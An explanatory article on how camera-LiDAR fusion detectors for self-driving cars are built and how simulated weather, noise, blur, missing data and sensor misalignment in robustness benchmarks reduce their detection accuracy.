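# Why camera-LiDAR fusion for autonomous driving loses accuracy when images and point clouds are corrupted

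## Cameras, LiDAR and the ways a detector combines them

Camera-LiDAR fusion combines camera images with laser distance measurements. Self-driving vehicles use it to find and follow the cars, pedestrians and cyclists around them. A LiDAR (light detection and ranging) sensor sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Each reflection yields one point in space, and the points together form a point cloud. A neural network takes in the images and the point cloud and outputs a box for each object, giving the object's position, size and heading. The vehicle's path-planning software uses these boxes.

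Engineers train and rank these networks mostly on clean recordings. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (Yu et al., 2022) reports that the standard datasets come from expensive data-collection vehicles whose makers minimize hardware errors. An ordinary car drives through fog, vibrates, gets mud on its lenses and loses data on the way to its computer. Researchers call the resulting changes to the sensor data corruptions, a term that covers fog, pixel noise, blur and missing points but not deliberate attacks on the network. Corruptions reduce accuracy, sometimes slightly and sometimes almost to zero. The size of the drop depends on what the sensor lost, how the network combines its two inputs and, more than one might expect, how experimenters measure it.

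### What each sensor measures

A camera pixel records the colour and brightness of light arriving from one direction. It does not record distance, and a small car nearby can cover the same pixels as a larger one farther away. *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), which introduced one of the main driving datasets, describes the two sensors as complementary. Cameras capture edges, colour and lighting accurately enough to classify an object and place it within the image. LiDAR provides less information about what an object is but locates it precisely in three dimensions.

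Cameras produce much denser data than LiDAR. Each nuScenes car carries six cameras that together cover 360 degrees, and one LiDAR whose 32 laser beams rotate 20 times a second. The LiDAR measures distance to within 2 centimetres, but it returns at most 1.4 million points per second, or about 70,000 per rotation, while a single camera image has 1.44 million pixels. The points also become sparser with distance. An annotated object can contain up to 12,000 points at 3 metres, but at most about 100 at 80 metres. Bicycles typically return few points because they are thin.

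To combine the two streams, the software has to match pixels and LiDAR points that come from the same spot in the world. Engineers calibrate the sensors beforehand by measuring their relative position and angle, and store the result as a matrix that converts LiDAR coordinates into camera coordinates. The sensors also have to be synchronized. On the nuScenes cars, each camera takes its image when the laser sweeps across the middle of the camera's view. An error in position, angle or timing is called a misalignment, and it makes the software match pixels with the wrong points even when each sensor works perfectly.

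### One car, from raw data to a box

*CLOCs* (Pang, Morris and Radha, 2020) describes the usual output formats. A 2D detector draws upright rectangles on the image, each with four pixel coordinates and a confidence score. A 3D detector describes a box with seven numbers (height, width, length, three position coordinates, and its rotation angle about the vertical axis) and gives it a score. The nuScenes task also requires a velocity and an attribute, such as whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing. A tracker links the boxes of successive frames so that the same car keeps the same identity number.

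Suppose a car stands 20 metres ahead. *BEVFusion* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) describes a detector of the same name that processes the data as follows.

The laser returns points from the surfaces of the car that face the sensor. The LiDAR branch, the part of the network that handles point clouds, sorts these points into voxels, which are cells of space 7.5 centimetres wide. Layers of learned filters then compute a feature, a list of numbers that summarises the local shape, for each occupied region. Finally, the branch flattens the features along the vertical axis into a top-down grid called the bird's-eye view (BEV). The car's features sit at the right distance on this grid because the laser measured that distance.

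The camera branch maps pixels onto the same grid. It shrinks each image to 256 by 704 pixels and computes 32 by 88 features from it, one for every patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Placing a feature on the grid requires a distance, which the image does not contain, so the network predicts a probability for each of 118 distances, half a metre apart, between 1 and 60 metres. It then places a copy of the feature at each distance along the line of sight, weighted by the probability of that distance. If most of the probability for a feature on a car lies between 18 and 22 metres, the car's colour and texture are spread over a four-metre strip. Six cameras produce about two million copies per frame, and the network pools those that land in the same square of the grid, which may be 40 centimetres wide, for instance. The square a copy lands in depends only on the calibration, so Liu and colleagues compute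 the assignment once, in advance.

The network now has two maps of the same ground, and it fuses them simply by stacking the camera and LiDAR numbers for each square. Further filter layers combine neighbouring squares, which partly compensates for camera features that a wrong depth put slightly out of place. The last part of the network, the detection head, computes one heat map per object class, whose peaks mark the centres of objects, and estimates each object's size, heading and velocity. For the car ahead, it produces a peak in the "car" map and, from that, a box.

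### Late, cascaded and deep fusion

BEVFusion joins its branches in the middle of the network. Other designs join them elsewhere, and Gao, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Robustness of AI-enabled Multi-sensor Fusion Systems*, sort them by that place. Write I for the image, P for the point cloud and ⊕ for the operation that joins two inputs. Their definitions then come down to this:

- Late fusion: boxes = D₁(I) ⊕ D₂(P), where D₁ and D₂ are complete detectors.
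- Cascaded fusion: boxes = D(G(I) ⊕ P), where G extracts guidance from the image, usually 2D boxes, and D is a detector that works on the points so selected.
- Deep fusion: boxes = H(F₁(I) ⊕ F₂(P)), where F₁ and F₂ compute features and H turns the joined features into boxes.

Gao and colleagues call cascaded fusion "weak fusion". They set aside early fusion, which merges the raw data, because it is uncommon in such systems. Labels vary considerably between papers, and some authors count cascades as early fusion, so the formulas identify a method more reliably than the names do.

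CLOCs, a late-fusion system by Pang and colleagues, runs a 2D detector and a 3D detector separately and projects every 3D box onto the image. For each 2D and 3D box that overlap, it records the amount of overlap, the two confidence scores and the object's distance from the LiDAR. A small network turns these four numbers into a new score, and each 3D box keeps its highest score across all the 2D boxes it overlaps. A 3D box with no overlapping 2D box stays in the list, with −1 in place of the missing overlap and image score. The image can therefore raise or lower a box's score, but it cannot add a box that the LiDAR detector did not propose. Pang and colleagues therefore feed in all candidates, 70,400 per frame with one of their LiDAR detectors, before removing duplicates. *CLOCs-R* (2026) adds radar for objects at long range.

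In a cascade, each stage works only on what the previous stage passes to it. *Frustum ConvNet* (Wang and Jia, 2019) starts with a 2D detector that draws a rectangle around a car in the image. The system extends the rectangle outward from the camera into a widening wedge and gathers the LiDAR points inside it. It cuts the wedge into overlapping slices along the line of sight (each slice is a frustum, a pyramid with its tip cut off), computes a feature for each slice and estimates the 3D box from the whole sequence. LiDAR points outside every 2D rectangle never reach the 3D stage. Because real 2D detectors do not bound objects exactly, Wang and Jia run a second pass over the points inside a slightly enlarged version of the first 3D box. This pass corrects for a loose rectangle but cannot recover a car that the image detector missed.

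Deep fusion methods differ in what the network attaches the image features to. Point-level systems attach them to LiDAR points. *EPNet* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2020), for example, enriches the features of the point cloud with image features one point at a time. This design leaves much of the image unused. Liu and colleagues report that, for a 32-beam sensor, less than 5% of camera features match a LiDAR point.

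Query-based systems attach image features to candidate objects. TransFusion, which several of the benchmarks below include, uses object queries, each a list of numbers representing one possible object at one place in space. Attention layers, which compute weighted averages with weights that depend on the data, then add relevant image features to each query. According to *MultiCorrupt* (Beemelmanns, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), TransFusion creates its queries from the point cloud alone and uses the image only to refine them.

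BEV systems such as BEVFusion assign camera and LiDAR features to squares of ground without first locating objects. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2026) call this the current mainstream approach and build their own detector on BEVFusion.

### Average precision, mAP and NDS

The detector gives every box a confidence score, and only boxes above a chosen cut-off count. Precision is the share of counted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that those boxes match. Lowering the cut-off tends to raise recall and lower precision. Average precision (AP) summarises this trade-off in one number, the area under the curve of precision against recall.

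Datasets use different criteria for counting a predicted box as correct. KITTI, an older dataset recorded in Karlsruhe with annotations only for the view ahead, uses intersection over union, which is the volume the predicted and true boxes share divided by the volume they cover together. The threshold is at least 0.7 for a car and 0.5 for a pedestrian or cyclist. nuScenes counts a box as correct if its centre is close enough to the true centre on the ground plane, regardless of overlap, and tests this with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres.

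A corruption that only shifts predicted boxes slightly should look worse on KITTI than on nuScenes. Suppose a predicted box is the right size for a 4-metre car but sits 80 centimetres too far forward. The predicted and true boxes share 3.2 metres of a combined 4.8, an overlap of 0.67, so KITTI counts a miss and a false alarm. On nuScenes, the same box passes three of the four distance limits. Caesar and colleagues chose centre distance partly because a small shift can leave a narrow object such as a pedestrian with zero overlap. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) gives another reason, which is that sparse LiDAR often cannot support an exact estimate of an object's extent.

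Mean average precision (mAP) on nuScenes is the average of AP over the four distance limits and ten object classes. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) adds the quality of the boxes:

NDS = (1/10) × [5 × mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, E))]

The sum runs over five average errors E, in position, size, heading, velocity and attribute, which the benchmark measures on boxes within 2 metres of a true object. Half the score comes from finding objects and half from describing them well. In the results of Caesar and colleagues, two early detectors, the LiDAR-based PointPillars and the camera-based MonoDIS, had almost the same mAP, 30.5% and 30.4%, but their NDS was 45.3% and 38.4%. The gap arose mainly because MonoDIS placed objects less exactly and misjudged their velocity by 1.55 metres per second on average. An error above 1 adds nothing to the score, so the velocity term of MonoDIS was zero.

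Trackers have a separate score, multiple object tracking accuracy (MOTA), which is 1 minus the rate of misses, false alarms and identity switches.

### Retained accuracy

To compare detectors that start from different levels, the robustness benchmarks divide accuracy on corrupted data by accuracy on clean data. The quotient is the retained accuracy, and a value of 1 means no loss. It appears under many names. Gao and colleagues write it as Rb, for robustness; Beemelmanns and colleagues as RA, for resistance ability; and Hao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *MSC-Bench*, as RS, for resilience score. Yu and colleagues use a plain R, and Ding and colleagues report its average as mRR, the mean resilience rate. Dong, Kang and colleagues, in *Benchmarking Robustness of 3D Object Detection to Common Corruptions in Autonomous Driving*, give the loss instead of the remainder. Their relative corruption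 error is

RCE = (clean − corrupted) / clean = 1 − retained accuracy

In one of their measurements, BEVFusion reaches 68.45 mAP on clean nuScenes data and 64.44 when Gaussian noise disturbs the camera pixels. It retains 64.44 / 68.45 = 0.94 of its accuracy. The RCE is the lost fraction, 4.01 / 68.45, or about 0.06.

Because each detector has a single clean score, a paper gets the same result whether it divides by that score before or after averaging. The choice of accuracy measure, however, makes a large difference. A detector with an mAP of 0.70 and five quality terms that average 0.74 has an NDS of 0.72. If a corruption hides half the objects from it and leaves its descriptions of the others unchanged, its mAP drops to 0.35 and its NDS to 0.545. The detector has then retained 0.50 of its clean mAP but 0.76 of its clean NDS. Hao and colleagues compute their detection scores from NDS and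 Ding and colleagues compute theirs from mAP, so the two sets of scores are not comparable without conversion.

### The benchmark suites

Six research groups produced most of the measurements of fusion under corruption. They all take broadly the same approach, which is to simulate changes to the images, the points or the alignment in a clean dataset, leave the ground-truth boxes unchanged, and run existing detectors on the result. The datasets are KITTI, nuScenes and Waymo Open. Tests on nuScenes usually use its validation set, which has 150 scenes and 6,019 annotated frames.

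| Suite | Dataset | Models tested | Corruptions | Severity levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues: nuScenes-R, Waymo-R | nuScenes, Waymo | 5: three fusion, one LiDAR-only, one camera-only | 7: two LiDAR, two camera, three misalignment | No common scale; settings differ by case |
| Dong and colleagues: KITTI-C | KITTI | 11: two fusion, six LiDAR-only, three camera-only | 24 | 5 |
| Dong and colleagues: nuScenes-C | nuScenes | 10: three fusion, three LiDAR-only, four camera-only | 27 | 5 |
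| Dong and colleagues: Waymo-C | Waymo | 3: one of each type | 27 | 5 |
| Gao and colleagues | KITTI | 7 fusion systems: three detectors, two trackers, two for depth completion | 11, plus two misalignments | 3 for the 11; separate steps for misalignment |
| Beemelmanns and colleagues: MultiCorrupt | nuScenes | 5 fusion detectors | 10 | 3 |
| Hao and colleagues: MSC-Bench | nuScenes | 6 fusion detectors, 4 map builders | 16, of which six pair a camera fault with a LiDAR fault | 3 |
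| Ding and colleagues | nuScenes | 7 fusion detectors, including their own | 18: three reductions in sensor coverage, six LiDAR, six camera, three both-sensor | 3, except for the reductions, which have their own steps |

In the row for Gao and colleagues, depth completion means filling in a distance for every pixel of an image. The map-building models in MSC-Bench output lane boundaries and crossings, not object boxes. Gao and colleagues call their data KITTI-C, but it is separate from the larger KITTI-C suite of Dong and colleagues.

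The suites differ in whether they corrupt one sensor or both. Yu and colleagues simulate one fault at a time, which isolates its effect but leaves out weather that affects the camera and LiDAR together. Dong and colleagues apply snow, rain, fog and strong sunlight to both sensors, and apply most noise to only one. MSC-Bench combines unrelated faults, such as a dead camera and a LiDAR with missing beams. In Dong and colleagues' tests, LiDAR-only detectors skip the camera corruptions and camera-only detectors skip the LiDAR ones, so their overall averages cover different corruptions. Dong and colleagues warn against comparing these averages across types of detector.

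Severity levels are also not comparable between suites. Visibility in the mildest fog is 104 metres in Gao and colleagues' suite and 300 in MultiCorrupt, although the densest settings are nearly the same, at 51 and 50 metres. MultiCorrupt reduces the 32-beam LiDAR to 16, 8 and then 4 beams. MSC-Bench removes 8, 16 and 20 beams, leaving 24, 16 and 12, so its middle level matches MultiCorrupt's mildest. The suites differ even more on spatial misalignment. Gao and colleagues rotate the LiDAR by up to 2 degrees about one axis at a time. MultiCorrupt's highest level applies a 3-degree rotation, but only with a probability of 0.6, so about four in ten of the samples averaged at that level are still correctly aligned.

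## How weather, noise, blur and distortion change an image and a point cloud

An image is a fixed grid of pixels, and most corruptions change only the pixel values. In a point cloud, which has no grid, each point has a position and an intensity (the strength of the reflection), so a corruption can dim a point, move it or remove it.

### Fog in the image

Fog droplets scatter some of an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into the camera's line of sight. Sakaridis, Dai and Van Gool (2017), in *Semantic Foggy Scene Understanding with Synthetic Data*, added fog to photographs of clear streets with the standard optical model, which treats each pixel as a mixture:

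I = J·t + A(1 − t), with t = exp(−βd)

J is the pixel's value in clear weather and I is its value in fog. A is the atmospheric light, the brightness and colour of the fog, and d is the distance to the object. The transmission t is the share of the object's light that reaches the camera. The extinction coefficient β is higher in denser fog. Visibility is the distance at which t falls to 5%, or about 3/β. Fog is defined as visibility below 1 kilometre, so β is at least 0.003 per metre.

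If visibility is 50 metres, β is about 3/50 = 0.06 per metre. For a car 30 metres away, t = exp(−1.8), so about 17% of the car's light reaches the camera and the fog supplies the other 83% of the mixture. Contrast also falls to about 17% of its original value, because the fog adds the same amount to every pixel at that distance. If the car has a brightness of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the road beside it 0.4 and the fog 0.8, then in the foggy image the car has a brightness of 0.70 and the road 0.73. The difference between the car and the road has fallen from 0.2 to 0.03.

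The model needs a distance for every pixel, which a sparse point cloud does not provide. Mohamed and Huang (2026), in *A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection*, first tried a network that fills the gaps between LiDAR points. In one scene it placed the sky 40 to 50 metres away, which would leave the sky far too clear. They switched to a network that estimates distance from the image alone, even though its typical error within LiDAR range was about twice as large (3.9 metres against 1.9). Errors at very long range don't matter, because the fog hides everything beyond a kilometre. Mohamed and Huang also make the fog grey, because fog droplets scatter all visible colours about equally and the fog in more than 2,000 real photographs was nearly neutral in colour.

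In the model, the fog is equally dense everywhere and A is constant across the image. Sakaridis and colleagues point out that a constant A is generally valid only by day.

For camera weather, the benchmark by Dong and colleagues uses image effects from ImageNet-C instead of this model. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C as a test set for image classifiers. The ImageNet-C fog is a random cloud pattern drawn by the diamond-square algorithm, which doesn't use distance, so the fog can hide a car at 10 metres as easily as one at 60.

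### Fog in the point cloud

A laser pulse crosses the fog twice, once on the way to an object and once on the way back. *Fog Simulation on Real LiDAR Point Clouds for 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2021) therefore multiplies the object's echo by exp(−2αR), where α is the extinction coefficient for the laser and R is the distance. In fog with 50-metre visibility, exp(−3.6), or about 3%, of the laser energy survives the round trip to a car 30 metres away, and less than 0.1% survives at 60 metres.

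The droplets also reflect part of the pulse straight back to the sensor, which is called backscatter. Hahner and colleagues add the two echoes:

P(fog) = exp(−2αR) · P(clear) + backscatter from the fog in front of the object

The backscatter is strongest close to the sensor. Within the first metre or two, the receiver's field of view covers only part of the area that the laser illuminates, and farther out, distance and attenuation quickly weaken the echo.

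For every point in the clean point cloud, the simulator compares the echo from the object with the echo from the fog. If the object's echo is stronger, the point stays in place and only loses intensity. If the fog's echo is stronger, the simulator moves the point along its beam to the distance where the backscatter peaks, then multiplies that distance by a random factor between ½ and 2. Without the random factor, all the false points would lie on a circle around the sensor. Each move removes a point from an object and adds a false one to the empty space in front of the sensor.

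The relative strength of the echoes also explains where false points appear in real recordings. In one foggy scene that Hahner and colleagues show, false points fill only the right side, where open space lies behind the guardrail. On the left of the road, a hill is close enough that its echo is stronger than the fog's. The simulator produces a similar half-circle of false points in a scene with a similar layout. However, it can only move points that exist in the clean recording, so it cannot create a false point for a beam that hit nothing in clear weather. In real fog, such a beam is especially likely to return one.

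Some sensors can report the last echo of each pulse as well as the strongest. The last echoes contain less noise, but Hahner and colleagues still found a significant number of false points among them.

### One fog for two sensors

A fair test of fusion must apply the same fog to the camera images and the LiDAR point clouds. Gao and colleagues set the same visibility for both. Beemelmanns and colleagues use Hahner's simulator for the point clouds and convert its parameters into fog for the images, as do Hao and colleagues. Mohamed and Huang compute the fog coefficients for both sensors from one visibility V, so that β = α = 3/V.

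This step assumes that fog attenuates visible light and the LiDAR's near-infrared light (often around 905 nanometres) equally. This is reasonable because scattering by droplets as large as those in fog depends only weakly on wavelength. The fraction of laser energy that survives the round trip is then the square of the camera's transmission, 0.17², or about 0.03. The LiDAR does not necessarily suffer more from this greater loss, because it can measure a distance from one detectable echo, while recognising a car in an image takes contrast across many pixels.

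Visibility is also a rough guide to backscatter, which depends on droplet size. *Effect of Fog Particle Size Distribution on 3D Object Detection* (2024) calculated backscatter from droplet sizes instead of using the usual visibility-based value. This lowered a LiDAR detector's accuracy on cars by about 10% in strong advection fog, which forms when moist air drifts over a cold surface, but gave comparable results in moderate fog. Estimates based on visibility may therefore understate the damage in the densest fog.

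### Rain

Most raindrops are too small or too far away to cover even one pixel. Tremblay, Halder and colleagues (2020), in *Rain rendering for evaluating and improving robustness to bad weather*, calculated that only 1.24% of drops cover a pixel or more on a KITTI camera when rain falls at 50 millimetres per hour. The rest act together like thin fog, with a transmission of

t = exp(−0.312 · r^0.67 · d)

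where r is the rainfall in millimetres per hour and d is the distance in kilometres.

The few larger drops appear as streaks. A particle simulator computes each drop's path during the exposure. The program then picks a streak of the right size from a database and warps it to fit the path. A drop acts like a lens with a 165-degree field of view, so its streak takes on the average colour of a wide area of the scene. Finally, the program blurs the streak if it is out of focus, blends it into the image and restores the image's original average brightness, as a camera's automatic exposure would. Tremblay and colleagues acknowledge that this physical model leaves out wet surfaces, reflections and clouds. They offer a second version in which a generative network first makes the scene look wet. Gao and colleagues take the rain in their camera images from an earlier version of this work, *Physics-Based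 Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (Halder, Lalonde and de Charette, 2019).

For LiDAR rain they use a simulator that Kilic, Hegde and colleagues (2021) present in *Lidar Light Scattering Augmentation (LISA)*. A laser beam widens with distance, and LISA scatters random drops inside this narrow cone. It then compares the object's echo with that of the brightest drop:

- If the drop's echo is stronger, the point moves to the drop.
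- If both echoes are too weak for the sensor to detect, the point disappears.
- Otherwise the point stays on the object but becomes dimmer, and its distance becomes less certain.

The standard deviation of the distance error is σ = ΔR / √(2 · SNR), where ΔR is the sensor's range accuracy and SNR is the signal-to-noise ratio. A signal one quarter as strong therefore doubles the error.

Even heavy rain absorbs and scatters far less light than dense fog. At 50 millimetres per hour, the formula that Kilic and colleagues use as a reference gives an extinction coefficient of about 0.004 per metre, and the camera formula above gives almost the same value. The coefficient for 50-metre fog is about 15 times as large. In this rain, 88% of the light from an object at 30 metres reaches the camera, and 78% of the laser energy remains after the round trip. Attenuation therefore causes little of the damage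 at short range, and most of the damage must come from streaks in the image and stray echoes in the point cloud.

LISA can also simulate fog, and the project page *corruption pattern* shows that Gao and colleagues drew on it for their LiDAR weather corruptions. Kilic and colleagues recommend a simpler version for fog, without random droplets, which dims, shifts and deletes points but never creates a false point near the sensor. If Gao and colleagues followed this advice, their fog thins out the point cloud, whereas the fog in MultiCorrupt moves points towards the car.

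### Snow and wet ground

Snowflakes are large enough to block part of a LiDAR beam. The simulator in *LiDAR Snowfall Simulation for Robust 3D Object Detection* (Hahner, Sakaridis and colleagues, 2022) models them as opaque, non-overlapping spheres placed at random around the sensor. The snowfall rate determines their number and size. For each beam, the simulator calculates which flakes are in its path and what fraction of the beam each one reflects. Each of these flakes produces an echo whose strength is proportional to that fraction and to 1/R², where R is the flake's distance from the sensor. The strongest echo becomes the measured point.

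Because of the factor 1/R², a nearby flake can return a stronger echo than a distant car. The simulated beam has an opening angle of 0.003 radians, so it is 3 centimetres wide at 10 metres. A 5-millimetre flake at that distance reflects one sixth of it. Suppose the other five sixths hit a car at 50 metres that is as reflective as the flake. The flake's echo is then proportional to (1/6)/10² and the car's to (5/6)/50², so the flake's echo is five times as strong. The sensor reports a point at 10 metres and misses the car.

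In the snow model, beams that hit no snowflake leave their points unchanged, whereas LISA weakens every point according to its distance. Simulated snow therefore damages a point cloud in patches, unlike simulated fog, which weakens all of it.

Snowfall usually comes with wet roads, where a thin film of water reflects part of the LiDAR pulse away from the sensor. The simulator finds the ground plane, calculates how much light a film up to 1.2 millimetres thick sends back, and deletes each road point whose echo falls below the sensor's noise level. Hahner and colleagues found that wet roads were the main cause of missing points on the road surface in Seeing Through Fog, a dataset of real drives in bad weather.

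Beemelmanns and colleagues use the snowfall simulator for MultiCorrupt with rates of 5, 35 and 70 millimetres per hour. Hahner and colleagues give the typical range of snowfall rates as 0 to 2.5 millimetres per hour, so even the mildest of these rates is twice the top of that range. MultiCorrupt assigns the images a matching snowfall level. Dong and colleagues again combine physical simulation for the points with ImageNet-C effects for the images, so no shared physical quantity links the snow in the images to the snow in the point clouds.

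All these simulators simplify real conditions. *Simulating Realistic LiDAR Data Under Adverse Weather for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) identifies attenuation in rain and snow as hard to model and uses a partly learned simulation instead. Dong and colleagues acknowledge a gap between simulated and real weather but report that detectors perform consistently on both.

### Darkness, overexposure and sunlight

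Gao and colleagues brighten or darken an image by converting it to HSV, a colour format that stores hue, saturation and brightness (called "value") separately, and changing only the brightness. MultiCorrupt overexposes images in the same format by adding 0.5, 0.6 or 0.7 to the brightness. If the scale ends at 1, as it usually does, adding 0.5 raises every pixel that was above 0.5 to maximum brightness. A white van in front of a pale sky then loses its outline, and later processing cannot recover it.

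In MultiCorrupt, Beemelmanns and colleagues simulate darkness by adding noise to the image, whereas Gao and colleagues' suite dims it. Light arrives as individual photons whose number varies at random, so a pixel that receives N photons on average fluctuates by about √N. This is 10% of the signal for 100 photons but 45% for 5. MultiCorrupt's noise parameter falls from 25 to 12 to 5 as severity rises, which is consistent with it being an average photon count.

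A LiDAR supplies its own light, so darkness hardly affects it. Strong sunlight can interfere with it because the sun also emits near-infrared light, as the LiDAR does. Dong and colleagues simulate this by adding large random errors to the positions of points in the direction of the sun.

### Noise on pixels and on coordinates

Gaussian noise adds a random number from a bell curve to every value, so most values change slightly and a few change a lot. Uniform noise draws the number from a fixed range in which every number is equally likely. Impulse noise leaves most values unchanged and changes a few drastically. In images, Hendrycks and Dietterich associate Gaussian noise with low light and impulse noise with bit errors, which are faults in the stored or transmitted data.

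The benchmarks apply noise of the same names to point clouds, where it moves the points instead of changing the values of fixed pixels. The flat side of a van turns into a thick, fuzzy layer, and some points may end up outside the van. For impulse noise, Gao and colleagues shift a subset of the points by a fixed rule.

Gao and colleagues attribute coordinate noise to vibration, stray reflections and inaccurate ranging, and Dong and colleagues also cite inaccurate ranging. Noise on all three coordinates fits vibration better than inaccurate ranging, because it also moves points sideways. A ranging error moves a point only along its beam, which is how LISA moves points.

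### Blur and lens distortion

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, an operation called convolution:

B(x) = Σ K(u) · I(x − u)

The weights in the kernel K add up to 1, so blur does not change the overall brightness. They lie along a line for motion blur and fill a disc for defocus blur.

Blur removes fine detail from an image, unlike noise, which adds false detail. If the camera shakes horizontally and spreads every pixel over a line of 9 pixels, an upright post 3 pixels wide becomes a smear 11 pixels wide with one third of its former contrast. The horizontal edge of a kerb stays sharp because it runs parallel to the motion.

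The diameter of the disc in defocus blur follows from the optics. Tremblay and colleagues use the standard formula to blur raindrops:

C = |d − p| · f² / (d · (p − f) · N)

where d is the distance to the object, p the distance at which the camera is in focus, f the focal length and N the f-number, which describes the lens opening. For objects much farther away than p, the fraction |d − p|/d is close to 1, so C barely changes. A camera that focuses too close therefore blurs all distant traffic about equally, and a single kernel for the whole image is a fair approximation. It is less accurate for the motion blur of a moving car, because nearby objects sweep across the image faster than distant ones.

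For "motion blur", MultiCorrupt (Beemelmanns et al.) adds Gaussian jitter to both the LiDAR points and the images, to imitate vibration, intense motion and the rolling shutter of a camera, which records an image row by row. MSC-Bench uses the same settings. A motion blur score from either benchmark therefore measures the effect of corrupting both sensors' data, whereas Gao et al. and Dong et al. blur only the image.

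A car's motion distorts its LiDAR point cloud because the car moves while the sensor rotates. A LiDAR that rotates 20 times a second takes 50 milliseconds per rotation, during which a car driving at 20 metres per second travels one metre. Software normally corrects the points using the car's measured movement. Dong and colleagues' "motion compensation" corruption simulates an imperfect correction by adding small errors to the car's recorded position and rotation. Their "moving object" corruption shifts the points inside the box of one fast object and blurs the same object in the image.

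Lens distortion bends straight lines. The project page of Gao and colleagues shows both common types, barrel distortion, which makes lines bulge outward, and pincushion distortion, which makes them curve inward. In the simplest standard model, a pixel at distance s from the image centre moves to s(1 + ks²), where k sets the strength. The shift is ks³, so a pixel halfway to the corner moves one-eighth as far as a pixel at the corner. This fits Gao and colleagues' observation that only the edges of their distorted images had visibly changed.

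### Missing data, crosstalk and misalignment

The remaining corruptions come from failing hardware, interference or unusual objects rather than from weather or optics. The table leaves out the reductions in LiDAR beams.

| Corruption | What it does to the data | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped points | Removes random points from the whole cloud | Beemelmanns and colleagues: 70, 80 or 90% |
| Incomplete echo | Removes readings from some of the laser's echoes | Hao and colleagues: drop ratio of 0.75, 0.85 or 0.95 |
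| Cutout | Removes all points in a random area, as when a puddle returns no echo | Dong and colleagues: five levels |
| Lost field of view | Limits the angle that the LiDAR covers, as when something blocks its view | Dong and colleagues: five levels |
| Crosstalk | Imitates pulses from other LiDARs, which create stray points | Hao and colleagues: 3, 7 or 12%; Dong and colleagues: strong noise on a small subset of points |
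| Local faults | Thins out, cuts or shifts points only inside the boxes of objects | Dong and colleagues: five types |
| Changed shape | Shears, scales or rotates an object in both sensors | Dong and colleagues: three types |
| Missing images | Removes whole camera images | Beemelmanns and colleagues: probability of 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6; Hao and colleagues: 2, 4 or 5 dead cameras, or random frame loss |
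| Partial signal loss | Removes random pixels or random points | Gao and colleagues: 10, 25, 50, 75 or 100% |

The effect of a LiDAR fault depends on which points are missing as well as how many. At their most severe, MultiCorrupt's beam reduction keeps 4 of 32 beams, or roughly an eighth of the points, and its random removal keeps a tenth. Random removal leaves a thin scatter of points over the whole of a nearby car, while beam removal leaves a few dense lines separated by wide gaps, where a distant pedestrian can receive no points.

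Gao and colleagues simulate spatial misalignment by rotating the LiDAR by 0.5, 1 or 2 degrees. They based these angles on the daily recalibration of the KITTI car, where errors reached 2.54 degrees in total but never exceeded 1.3 degrees about any single axis. The 2-degree rotation is therefore larger than any single-axis error in those records. Applied sideways, it shifts a point 20 metres away by 70 centimetres.

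Temporal misalignment pairs current data from one sensor with older data from the other. Gao and colleagues delay one sensor by 0.1 to 0.5 seconds, Dong and colleagues reuse the previous frame, and Beemelmanns and colleagues freeze frames at random. If a car approaches at 15 metres per second, a delay of 0.3 seconds means the two sensors record it at positions 4.5 metres apart, about the length of the car.

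## What a corrupted image does inside the camera branch

A camera branch recognises objects from their pixels and estimates their distance, and a corrupted image can disrupt both steps. The damage is easiest to measure in camera-only detectors, because they have no LiDAR data to compensate for it.

### From pixels to features

The branch begins with the backbone, a stack of learned filters that turns an image into features. Filters in the early layers typically find outlines by responding to differences between neighbouring pixels. Suppose the edge of a car is a step of 0.2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. If Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 disturbs every pixel, the difference between any two pixels carries a random error of 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14. False edges appear all over the road and the sky, and many are nearly as strong as the real one. Averaging over n pixels reduces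 the noise by a factor of √n, so the outline of a nearby van, which covers more pixels, can remain detectable under noise that hides a distant pedestrian.

Blur weakens the real edges instead. Blurring over 9 pixels turns the same step into a ramp that rises by about 0.02 per pixel, and a filter tuned to sharp steps barely responds to it.

*Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, 2024) measures how much image corruption changes the features inside a camera backbone. Its benchmark, RoboBEV, tests 30 camera-only models and three fusion models under eight image corruptions at three severity levels. For two backbones, ResNet and VoVNet-V2, the paper compares the Gram matrices of clean and corrupted images, which record how strongly each pair of features occurs together. Snow changed the matrix far more in ResNet (a relative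 error of 11.47) than in VoVNet-V2 (4.17), while motion blur changed it more in VoVNet-V2 (5.43) than in ResNet (2.10).

Some of the accuracy that the camera-only detector SRCN3D loses on corrupted images depends on its backbone, which processes the image before the detector places anything in space. In snow, SRCN3D retains 45% of its NDS with a ResNet backbone and 59% with VoVNet, but under motion blur it retains 61% with ResNet and 51% with VoVNet. Xie and colleagues attribute the difference to how the two networks pass features between layers. Their VoVNet models had also trained on a separate depth-estimation dataset first, which may explain part of the difference.

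Ding and colleagues separated the features in a fusion network that only the camera supplies from those that the camera and LiDAR share. Image corruptions changed the camera-only features strongly and the shared features slightly.

Weaker features produce lower peaks in the detection head's heat maps. The detector may still output a box for the car, but with a score of, say, 0.2 instead of 0.8, and false alarms from noise or snowflakes may now rank above it. Average precision then falls even though the car still has a box.

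### From features to a place on the ground

Like BEVFusion's camera branch, BEVDet and BEVDepth "lift" image features into the bird's-eye view by placing a copy at every possible distance, weighted by the predicted probability of that distance. The probabilities add up to 1, so any weight on a wrong distance reduces the weight on the right one. In a clear image of a car 20 metres ahead, the network might divide the weight evenly among the eight half-metre bins between 18 and 22 metres, which gives each bin 0.125. If corruption makes the prediction less certain and the weight is spread evenly from 10 to 30 metres, each of the 40 bins gets 0.025. The car's features at the right place are then one fifth as strong, and the rest are spread along 20 metres of road.

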